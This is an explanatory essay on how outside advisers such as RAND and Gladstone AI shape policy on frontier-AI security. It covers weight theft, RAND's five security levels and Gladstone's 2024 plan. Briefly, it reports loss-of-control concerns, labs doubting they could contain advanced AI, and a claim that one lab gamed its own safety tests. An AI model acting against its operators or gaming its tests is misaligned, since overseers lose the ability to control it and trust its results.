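# Policy advice on the security risks of advanced AI: how outside research groups and consultancies make recommendations, and what institutions do with them

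## Who advises on AI security and how a recommendation is built

Policy advice on AI security comes from outside groups, ranging from research institutes to management consultancies. They advise institutions on how to protect themselves or the public from the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. The institution may be a ministry, a legislature, a regulator or a developer, which is a company that trains such models. Each recommendation proposes an action to someone who could carry it out.

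Most of the advice concerns theft, misuse or loss of control. Thieves want a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Misuse means using a model, stolen or rented, to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, thinks this could happen without anyone wanting it, because decision-makers might miss the danger, or see it and fail to coordinate.

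Institutions have a new reason to ask for help. On the night of 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an attack and took services offline. Four days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). He did not say whether AI tools had helped human hackers or carried out the attack on their own, and the government named no suspect. But he commissioned a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and, as LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reported, asked the DWP for an "expert-led review".

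### Five kinds of adviser

Some governments employ their own experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, puts the budget of its American counterpart at $10 million. Institutions without such staff have to seek outside advice, and those with them often do too. The advice they get depends on who pays the adviser, who sets the question, who owns the text, and whether anyone else can read it. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual contracts vary.

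| Adviser | Who pays | Who sets the question | Who owns the text | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned specialist firm | The client | The client | Client or firm, by contract | If the client agrees |
| Grant-funded research institute | Foundations and donors | The institute, within the purpose of the grant | The institute | Nearly always |
| Evaluator working with developers | Donors, governments or developers | Evaluator and developer together | Usually the evaluator | Often, minus company secrets |
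| Appointed expert panel | The government that appoints it | That government | Government or panel | Usually |
| Management consultancy | The client | The client | Client or firm, by contract | Seldom, apart from the firm's general surveys |

Real organisations can fit more than one of these rows. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists $469.7 million in revenue for its 2025 financial year, a little over half of it from American defence, national security and homeland security agencies and about a fifth from contributions and foundations. In most of its work, then, RAND resembles the commissioned firm, answering questions that clients bring. Gifts pay for work on questions that no client has asked. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. He put the money into RAND's Technology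 and Security Policy Center. Such a grant lets the institute choose its own questions within the funder's chosen field, though an institute that hopes for another grant has some reason to consider how the funder will react to the results. Epoch AI, a smaller institute that tracks AI progress, depends more plainly on the same funder. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving for October 2026 alone.

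METR takes care to avoid developers' money. It is funded by donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier AI companies, and by a small amount of income from a contract with the European AI Office. But it does accept free use of the companies' models, in amounts it describes as significant, and an evaluator would find this access harder to refuse than money. METR would have had little to assess in its Frontier Risk Report if Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not all taken part. METR's *Why donate?* describes the report as a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies.

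When a government appoints a panel, it chooses who counts as an expert. In 2023, the external advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, it also included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, so some members of the external board already worked for the state.

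Specialist firms know the attackers' methods and may also sell defenses against them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that Dan Lahav, the security company's chief executive, co-wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights, so a commercial firm and a nonprofit institute both contributed to the same recommendations. Management consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte sell AI security as one service among many, and outsiders mostly see the surveys and guides they publish under their own names.

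### From threat to recommendation

A recommendation begins with a threat analysis, which describes who could do harm, by what route, with what resources and to what effect. It should end with a way to check that somebody has acted. The full sequence is asset, attacker, route, likelihood and harm, control, responsible actor, legal or practical means, deadline, and test of completion. The example that follows is invented, including the company and every number.

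Northmere, a developer, keeps the weights of its best model in a one-terabyte file on its own servers. That file is the asset. The attacker is a criminal group that buys stolen logins in bulk and would sell the weights to a foreign state. As for the route, an engineer types her password into a forged login page, the group signs in as her, discovers that her account can read the weights, and copies the file out over a weekend. (Real analysts take this route seriously. RAND's report sorts 38 of them into nine categories, and the compromise of existing credentials is one of the nine in the summary by a law firm, Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*.)

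The adviser has to guess the likelihood of a theft, preferably using the company's records. At Northmere, 400 accounts can read the weights. Past tests suggest that about 3 employees in 100 give away a login each year, so about twelve of those accounts are compromised in a normal year. Suppose that one stolen login in fifty reaches a buyer who understands what it gives access to. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21%. A theft would leave a capable model in hostile hands permanently, since nobody can recall a copied file. Few real advisers have such precise numbers. RAND's report instead estimates how feasible each route is for different classes of attacker, as Irregular explains, which requires less detailed data.

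A control is a measure that breaks the route somewhere, and the adviser proposes two. The first is for Northmere to cut the accounts that can read the weights from 400 to 10, which lowers the expected number of stolen logins from twelve a year to 0.3 and the yearly chance of theft to about 0.6%. The 0.6% assumes that attackers target the ten remaining users no harder than anybody else, which is doubtful because a group that learns their names will go after them. The adviser therefore also proposes capping outgoing traffic from the servers at 10 gigabytes a day, so that a thief would need 100 days to copy the whole file.

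The steps so far are technical, but the remaining ones require knowledge of how an institution runs, which technical advisers may lack. The recommendation names Northmere's head of security as the person responsible. Her means is written authority from the chief executive to withdraw researchers' access without their managers' consent. Without it, she would lose her first dispute with a team that has a training run to finish. If the advice were for a ministry, the means might be a clause in a contract to buy the model, which is quicker than a statute. The deadline is 90 days. For the test, an outside team gets two working logins and two weeks to try to copy out a dummy file of the same size. The team should be unable to open the file with an ordinary engineer's login. With one of the ten, it should copy out no more than the 140 gigabytes the cap allows, and Northmere's staff should detect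 the copying while it is happening.

The recommendation "Northmere should improve security" passes the early steps, because nobody disputes that weights are valuable or that thieves exist. But it doesn't specify a control, so a staff awareness course would count even if all 400 accounts stayed open. It also doesn't give anyone the job or the authority to do it. It has no deadline, and no test could show that it hadn't been done. The company could truthfully report that it had followed the advice in the same week as the theft.

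Governments write this way too. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger protection against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that ministers had undertaken only to consider, explore and look at things. She found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Narayan's speech did contain one figure of the right sort, since the public could see if it got worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

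Sometimes there is a better reason for vagueness. An executive at the software company Okta, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, wanted ministers to consider "kill switches" for AI agents in a pending cyber security bill. The bill offers a legal means of doing this, but the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had warned in a 2026 report that the kill switch is still a metaphor rather than proven engineering, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. Scientists have yet to establish what evidence would show that a deployed system can be safely shut down. Testing whether a recommendation has been carried out is therefore partly an open research problem for loss of control, whereas for stolen weights it takes money and effort. An adviser may also stay vague on purpose, because a ministry will often accept a broad recommendation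 that it would refuse in detail, though it then commits itself to little.

### Framing and delivery

Framing a recommendation means choosing which problem to say it solves. Northmere's ten accounts and its traffic cap would be the same whether the adviser presented them as protection against catastrophe, espionage or Chinese competition. The framing matters largely because it affects who listens. Intelligence services are interested in espionage, trade and industry officials in competition, and whoever is responsible for AI safety, if anyone is, in catastrophe.

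The choice also affects which risks are left out. An argument based on foreign theft does not cover a model that nobody stole but that its own operators cannot stop. The British government has tried to address both risks. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) presented the AI Security Institute's research as a contribution to shared security with allies, then cited a warning from an international panel under Bengio that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. RAND's report on model weights addressed a related concern with five security levels, which were meant to give developers and policymakers a shared technical language for threats and protections.

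The party in power also affects whose advice is used, at least in the United States. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, examined 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Congressional committees drew more on left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and more on right-leaning ones under Republican control. The data predate most advice on frontier AI, but advisers who want to be heard whichever party wins the next election have an obvious reason to frame their recommendations in terms both parties can use.

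Some forms of advice leave the recipient more work than others. Officials who receive a commissioned report, or a written submission to a consultation or inquiry, still have to turn its prose into rules. Draft legal text saves them that work, and a template leaves them almost nothing to do. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), a study of what American states tell their schools about AI, found a template from TeachAI, an outside group, word for word in Wyoming's guidance and in adapted form in West Virginia's and Utah's. School guidance is very different from preventing the theft of model weights, but an agency short of staff and expertise has the same motive to borrow in either field.

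Private briefings leave the smallest public record. In late November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The public knows this because he read parts of the letter to MPs, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported. The institute is part of the state, so this was not outside advice, but a letter from an outside group could also have stayed private. That weekend Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed them about the pace of progress. Any recommendations they made to him are not public.

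Secondment is the loan of an adviser's employee to the institution, where they may draft the paper that their colleagues outside are trying to influence. Training programmes are a slower way to put people with the relevant knowledge into government. Part of a $2.5 million gift to RAND in May 2025 went to a training programme in technology policy, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

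### Uptake and attribution

Uptake is what an institution does with advice, and it has four grades: citing the advice, adopting it in a text, implementing it, and obtaining the intended effect. At Northmere, a mention in a board paper would be citation, and a security policy with a limit of ten accounts would be adoption. Implementation would mean that 390 people had lost their access, and the intended effect would be that a stolen login no longer led to stolen weights. An institution can stop at any grade, and claims of "impact" often don't distinguish between these grades.

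Citations are the easiest measure of uptake to count, but they don't show what officials did with the advice. Kim and colleagues found that when American government bodies cite policy documents that draw on scientific papers, they cite think tanks more often than other government bodies or intergovernmental ones. Adoption can come quickly when the institution asked for the advice. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, commissioned a plan for AI from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford within days of his election. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response, he endorsed the plan and undertook to take its recommendations forward. Even a well-specified commitment may not be carried out, however. Britain had a target of securing all government organisations against known cyber vulnerabilities by 2030, with an actor, a deadline and something to measure. Martin recalls that the government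 admitted it could not meet this target when it launched a new plan in January 2026.

Attribution means showing that an institution would not have acted as it did without the advice. Advisers' own claims of influence are weak evidence of this. *State of the Sector Report 2025* (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, 2025) surveyed 333 think tanks in 102 countries, and 70% said they had contributed directly to a specific public policy in the past five years. The think tanks chose whether to answer, and nobody checked their answers against governments' accounts. Those with a monitoring and evaluation team were about 2.5 times as likely to report a contribution. Such teams may improve the advice, or, as Ulloa and colleagues concede, they may just be better at finding and recording successes.

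It will be just as hard to tell whether advice caused any changes that follow the attack on the pensions department. If the expert-led review recommends fewer accounts with wide access and the department removes some, the cause may be the review, the attack itself, the parallel review of all departments, or an existing plan. Copied wording, as in Wyoming, is good evidence of where a text came from, but the state might have written its own guidance without the template. A draft that changed the week after a briefing is also useful evidence, as is an official's account of the decision, though officials have their own reasons to credit an adviser or forget one. A comparison with a similar institution that never got the advice would be better, which is why some researchers have run experiments on policymakers. Frontier AI offers few natural comparisons because there are only a handful of developers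 and they all follow the same news. Advice can also have more influence than the record shows, since an official who uses an idea from a private briefing without acknowledgement leaves no citation to count.

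## Gladstone AI's action plan for the US State Department

In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company, to assess the dangers of advanced AI. The contract was worth $250,000, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Gladstone delivered a 247-page plan on 26 February 2024. It recommended that the government license the training of powerful models, outlaw the largest training runs, and urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty.

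### How the firm got the commission

Gladstone had been looking for a client for some time. Its founders included Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had already built and sold an AI company. They told TIME that they began briefing officials in 2021, and that many officials agreed the risks were serious but thought they were another department's job. Late that year they found a willing audience in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the contract.

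The firm therefore helped create the demand that it later met. This was not improper, but the bureau had heard its future adviser's view of the problem before it wrote the question. Gladstone also had a stake in one of its recommendations, because it sold briefings to officials and advised the government to invest heavily in educating officials about AI. In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Jeremie Harris described the firm as a neutral technical expert with no outside funding and no ties to anyone with an interest in the result.

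The State Department's nonproliferation bureau asked a narrow question and could have acted alone on a yes or no answer. Gladstone responded with a plan for the whole federal government. Most of the plan was addressed to people who had not requested it, because the bureau cannot create a regulator or rewrite liability law.

### What 200 conversations can establish

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) say in *Defense in Depth* that they worked for thirteen months and spoke to more than 200 people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety groups and the frontier developers. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the team already knew who mattered in the field and tried to hear every informed view, including those of sceptics. Gladstone also held workshops at which weapons experts from several agencies challenged its analysis and recommendations,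 though their objections are not public. The workshops may have been more useful than another hundred interviews, since some participants might have had to carry out the plan.

The evidence that drew most attention came from employees of AI companies. Gladstone named neither them nor their companies. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes several of their accounts. One person complained of a lax approach to safety at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain a human-level AI, although the lab expected to build one soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its own safety tests. Jeremie Harris later told The Washington Times (2024) about staff who took their laptops to Starbucks to work on AI.

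Gladstone's sources had a reason to stay anonymous, as many feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke out. Insiders can also reveal things that outsiders can't observe. If an employee truthfully reports an unsupervised experiment, then at least one lab has run one, and an inspector would know where to look. But the accounts can't show how common the practice is. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who agreed with most of Gladstone's picture, raised this objection in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). He pointed out that a key passage on the labs' lack of countermeasures relied on three people, and that a sceptic could assume they were the three most worried of the 200 consulted. He wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their lab unprepared, though even that figure would have described a hand-picked sample. Because Gladstone named no companies, readers could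 not compare them and the companies could not answer a specific charge. Google DeepMind told The Washington Times only that it took security seriously.

Gladstone asked experts at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan reports in the CNN story *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that Gladstone itself warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. The question was also loosely worded, and Mowshowitz wondered whether an election swung by AI would count. No recognised catastrophe of this kind happened in 2024, but that does little to discredit the estimates, since even the highest implied an 80% chance that none would.

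The firm's claims about theft grew stronger over time. In the plan, Gladstone judged that attempts to steal models would probably succeed "if they have not already". In June 2024 Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that American work "is just being stolen on a routine basis". In April 2025 he and his brother published a second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), in which they wrote that lab insiders had told them of regular thefts of model weights by foreign states. They considered it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party had penetrated every American frontier lab. The public cases they listed as support include a phishing campaign against OpenAI's staff, a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, and the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key, but none is a theft of model weights.

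Mowshowitz found it strange that no stolen model had ever turned up. A security official at one lab apparently found this reassuring, which the Harrises thought naive, because a spy has no reason to reveal what he stole. They are right that models could have been stolen without turning up, but this doesn't prove that any were, and the claim about weights still depends on witnesses whom nobody else can question.

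### The five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues organised the plan into five "lines of effort", a term from military planning. The early ones were meant to allow time for the later ones.

The executive branch would carry out the first line, interim safeguards, within one to three years. It would set up an AI Observatory to track frontier AI, impose temporary safety rules on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and tighten controls on the supply of advanced chips. Mowshowitz reports that Gladstone listed four laws that might give the president this power, including the Defense Production Act, but admitted that they might not apply. Its fallback was to ask companies to comply voluntarily. Mowshowitz did not expect the major developers to accept a voluntary pause without much stronger evidence.

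Under the second line, preparedness, federal agencies would jointly form working groups, train officials, agree on warning signs of a dangerous incident, and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. Under the third, the government would fund research on AI safety and develop standards for developers. The executive summary sets no time horizon for either. Gladstone cautioned regulators against relying on tests of models, partly because a developer who knows the questions can tune a model to pass, and partly because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that none exists.

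The plan assigned its fourth line of effort to Congress, with a horizon of four years or more. Congress would create the Frontier AI Systems Administration, a regulator with power to make rules and grant licences. Developers would need its permission to train and deploy models above a set level of computing power, and training above a second, higher level would be illegal. Congress would also pass civil and criminal liability laws covering damage by AI. Emergency powers would let the government suspend licences and, at the extreme, halt development across the industry. A company could sue for its losses if an emergency order later proved unjustified.

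The last line of effort would extend the same safeguards to other countries. American diplomats would first build a consensus on catastrophic risk, then seek a treaty, an International AI Agency to verify compliance, and joint controls with allies on the chip supply chain. Of all the lines of effort, this was the closest to the State Department's ordinary work. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why China would sign a treaty or what would happen if it did not.

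The five lines of effort are more specific about who should act than about anything else. Each is assigned to at least a branch of government, but the deadlines are spans of years, and the executive summary gives officials no way to judge when the Observatory or the contingency plans are good enough. Harris and colleagues called their recommendations "semi-flexible" and were content for existing offices to take on some of the work, but they were much more exact about how long a rival should need to build a dangerous model.

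### The breakout timeline

Nuclear specialists use "breakout time" to mean the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. Gladstone adapted the idea for the State Department, which already knew the concept. Its AI breakout timeline is the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that matches the current state of the art, under stated assumptions. A longer timeline gives a government more warning. The officials writing contingency plans under the plan's second line of effort would specify how much warning they needed, and the regulator would set its limits accordingly.

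Harris and colleagues illustrated this with a regime under which training an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, is meant to take 18 months under worst-case assumptions. The illustrative calculation below, which is not Gladstone's own, estimates how many chips that would allow. It assumes that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the Epoch AI estimate that Mowshowitz cites. It also assumes that the chips are Nvidia H100s, which one of Mowshowitz's readers put at 989 trillion operations a second, and that a real training run achieves 40% of that speed (its utilisation).

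- Eighteen months is about 4.73 × 10⁷ seconds.
- Spreading 2 × 10²⁵ operations over that time takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- One chip delivers 989 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 4.0 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.
- Dividing the second rate into the first gives about 1,070 chips.

To keep an actor 18 months away from GPT-4, then, a government would have to keep it below about 1,070 H100s, or 134 servers of eight chips each. That is few compared with the 350,000 H100s the same reader credited Meta with by the end of 2024, which could complete the same training run in about 40 hours at 40% utilisation. The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If the actor ran its chips at their full rated speed, which nobody achieves in practice, about 430 would be enough. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, 107 would be enough at 40% utilisation.

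Harris and colleagues wrote that controlling chips might be the most important requirement for long-term safety, but conceded that it could eventually become impractical if better algorithms kept reducing the computing power that models need. They raised the option of blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but acknowledged that this could hurt American companies and might not be feasible.

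The plan's example numbers drew more criticism than the idea behind them. A chart divided models into tiers starting at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, and treated the top tier, which already included GPT-4, as too dangerous to develop for now. Mowshowitz objected that this would take the industry backwards, and said the lowest realistic threshold for a ban was 10²⁷. One of the plan's authors replied under his post that every threshold was only an example of how to calculate one, since any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway, so the plan should have used ones its authors would defend. Another reader argued for starting low, because if algorithms keep improving and regulators never lower a threshold once they have set it, one that looks absurdly strict today may be about right in a few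 years.

### The reception

The State Department distanced itself from the plan from the start. The first page carries a notice that the plan's views are not those of the department or the US government. When TIME first reported on the plan on 11 March 2024, the day of publication, the department had not answered several requests for comment. An official then confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report and repeated that the views were not the government's. The White House pointed to President Biden's existing executive order on AI and urged Congress to legislate. The department gave its fullest answer in June, when it told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" that officials "may reference".

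Greg Allen, who ran an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to ban training runs above a threshold of computing power. It then required more transparency from developers who used more than a certain amount of computing power, and he expected this policy to continue "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier Allen would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold, which the government had since adopted.

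The proposed limits on open models, whose weights anyone can download, drew a different sort of criticism. Allen sympathised with the concern but asked whether developers of such models would move to Europe, where American law does not reach. William Falcon, the head of the AI software company Lightning AI, called the alarm about open models silly and thought closed ones more likely to cause a disaster. Edouard Harris told TIME that he valued open source and had spent a long time looking for alternatives. He and his co-authors settled on the limits because a user with the weights can cheaply strip out a model's safeguards, and a developer can't take a published model back. These reasons address Falcon's objection better than Allen's, which was about enforcement.

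Other critics questioned the report's evidence or its authors. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, endorsed a social media post that apparently mocked the survey as unscientific. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt noted that Edouard Harris had once taken seriously a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which reflects his outlook but has little bearing on whether the labs are secure. According to *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), many people dismissed the report for its lack of evidence, while others praised its practical suggestions. Mowshowitz thought the plan's structure was sound but its thresholds were far too strict, and he doubted that the interviews would convince an informed sceptic. He also found no reply to what he considered the best argument against regulation, that governments tend to do it badly.

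### From a regulator to a national project

By then Beall had left the firm. On the day the plan came out, he and the Republican consultant Brendan Steinhauser launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums). It aimed to get an AI safety law through Congress by the end of 2024, but Congress passed none. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that Gladstone had no say in the timing. Even so, Beall had co-written a supposedly neutral assessment and was raising money for a campaign on the same subject the day it appeared.

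Gladstone also turned to Congress, announcing in June 2024 a series of briefings and a guide for legislators condensed from the plan (Gladstone AI, 2024). In the guide, it called on Congress to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection.

The second report, published in April 2025, took another year and more than 100 interviews. The interviewees now included former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. The 2024 plan had focused on two dangers, weaponised AI and loss of control, both made worse by competition between companies. The 2025 report treated Chinese espionage and sabotage as the main danger. In it, the Harrises described how the government might build and protect a national project to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. They left open whether the state should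 own the labs, hire them or only offer them incentives.

Some of the evidence was better this time because it came from a specialist who had examined a particular building and from the person responsible for its security. In November 2024 Gladstone toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. Gladstone valued the facility at $2 billion. It blacked out the method of attack and much of the remedy, so readers can't check the claim, but a government with access to the site could.

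The recommendations also became more specific. The Harrises wanted anyone designing a data centre for frontier models to have the plans tested by people with experience of state sabotage. One Taiwanese company supplies 70% of the small controller chips that supervise servers, so they asked for an American substitute and suggested that the government guarantee purchases to create a market. They recommended RAND's highest security level for the most valuable systems.

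Gladstone kept several of its 2024 proposals after changing its framing. It still called for controls on the chip supply chain, with more emphasis on moving production to the United States, and still demanded that developers protect their models. The AI Observatory had been meant to inform the government about what the labs were building, and Gladstone now complained that Beijing might know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington did. It still expected binding rules, but in a narrower form, with the president or Congress imposing stricter security requirements on the largest data centre operators. It also still saw loss of control as a reason for caution, though it now weighed that risk against the need for speed.

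The licensing agency, the cap on training, the liability laws, the limits on open models and the treaty do not appear in the second report's executive summary or chapter headings. In 2024 Harris and colleagues warned that competition between states could set off an arms race, but a year later the brothers wrote that the race had begun and that an American project should help to disrupt its rivals.

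The idea of a government AI project predated the change of president in January 2025. While Jeremie Harris was working on the first plan, a researcher at one lab privately urged him to recommend nationalisation. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay predicting a government project, and a congressional commission on China formally recommended one. The Harrises also talked to dozens of congressional offices to learn what politicians would accept, so they were following opinion in the labs and in Washington as well as trying to lead it.

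### What became of the proposals

Later federal measures resemble parts of the 2024 plan, but this is weak evidence that the plan influenced them. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, describes one such measure, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which set worldwide rules on access to advanced chips and which President Trump later rescinded. Gladstone had asked for tighter chip controls, but the US had begun restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, before the firm started work on the plan.

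Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for officials to explore checking where chips are, an idea that may have more than one source. Gladstone had suggested a related measure, tying export licences to on-chip technology that would reveal a chip's use in large training runs. A researcher at the think tank IAPS says that he and a colleague wrote the first full report on location checks in 2024, and IAPS has promoted them since.

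NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecoms and internet policy, recommended that the government do its own research on open models and build up expertise. This is closer to Gladstone's second line than to its proposed ban. Executive Order 14409 gives the director of the National Security Agency a role in deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", which has something in common with the Observatory. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the criticism that the same official sets the standards and applies them, with no outside check.

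| Line of effort | Measures that resemble it | Measures that cite the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interim safeguards | Chip framework of January 2025, since rescinded; designation of frontier models under Executive Order 14409 | None known |
| 2. Preparedness | NTIA's advice to build federal expertise on open models | None known |
| 3. Research and standards | Testing standards that Biden ordered in October 2023, before the plan | None known |
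| 4. Licensing and liability | Reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the same 2023 order; an executive order of June 2026 bans mandatory licensing | None known |
| 5. International law and supply chain | Call in the 2025 AI Action Plan to explore location checks on chips | None known |

The third and fourth rows include measures that predate the plan, so Gladstone cannot have caused them by delivering it. The later measures have other plausible sources. The workshops and briefings may have had influence without leaving a public record, but the State Department's statement that it "may reference" the work does not commit it to citing the work.

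The bureau wanted the report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. That decision would be the best test of the plan's influence on the bureau, but the State Department did not reply when TIME asked what it had decided.

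## RAND's security levels for protecting AI models

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* collects methods of theft, most of which had worked on other targets, judges who could use them against an AI developer, and sets out what it would take to stop each kind of thief. This approach avoided the difficulty with Gladstone's claim that foreign states had stolen model weights, which depended on witnesses whom nobody else could question. RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the final one in May 2024. The main product is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Google DeepMind has since used the scale in its safety framework, and a separate group has begun to turn SL5 into the kind of standard that RAND said it was not writing.

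The researchers were thinking mostly about future models. Sella Nevo, who led the work, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it was "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years. RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because an engineer can memorize a model's design but not terabytes of numbers. RAND left out the theft of designs and training data, sabotage, and misuse by ordinary customers.

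### Routes and attackers

RAND sorted its 38 routes to the weights into nine categories. Four cover familiar digital break-ins, such as stolen logins and software flaws. The others are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. RAND usually listed a route only if there was a documented case of its use. It also included some new routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few advanced ones solely because several unnamed experts said states had used them in secret.

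The researchers then defined five classes of attacker by staff, time, budget and existing access. RAND named each class, using labels such as "amateur attempts", but treated the names as examples and the definitions as binding. The fifth column below, calculated from RAND's scores, shows how many routes its experts rated above the minimum for each class.

| Attacker | Staff and skill | Time and budget | Existing advantages | Feasible routes (of 38) | Level meant to stop it |
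|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | None | 10 | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professional | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | 15 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or one employee with far fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access | 29 | SL3 |
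| Standard state operation | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical operations | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | 37 | SL4 |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure developed over decades | 38 | SL5 |

The third class of attacker can use 14 more routes than the second, the largest increase between classes. It includes both disgruntled researchers and criminal syndicates, which RAND grouped together only because defending against either costs about the same.

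### From a bribe to a benchmark

Each route has a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, a 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The target is an average technology company with only basic defences. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker materially closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

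RAND placed the measures against each attack route in the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 across the five classes of attacker, from amateurs up to top-priority state operations, so the defences against it belong in SL3. The benchmark for SL3 includes an insider threat programme and tight limits on who may use the weights. Those who still have access must work through software that makes copying difficult. The most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, so a bribed engineer would need an accomplice to carry them out. Planting a spy among job applicants scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so defences against it start at SL4, where the insider programme becomes more demanding and includes occasional tests of employees' integrity.

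RAND adjusted the lists with its experts rather than applying the rule mechanically, partly so that one failed control would not expose the weights. This was sensible, because the rule counts a score of 1 as infeasible even though it can mean a nearly one-in-five chance of success. An attack with a 10% chance of success scores 1, but ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). RAND warned that repeated attempts raise the odds.

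The finished benchmarks build on each other:

- **SL1** is mostly what a company gets by using modern cloud services and turning on their protections.
- **SL2** applies good industry practice everywhere, keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and requires outside reviews. It is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks at this level.
- **SL3** adds the measures against bribery described above, and two independent layers of security.
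- **SL4** isolates the stored weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and calls for four independent layers. The company also has to vet its investors.
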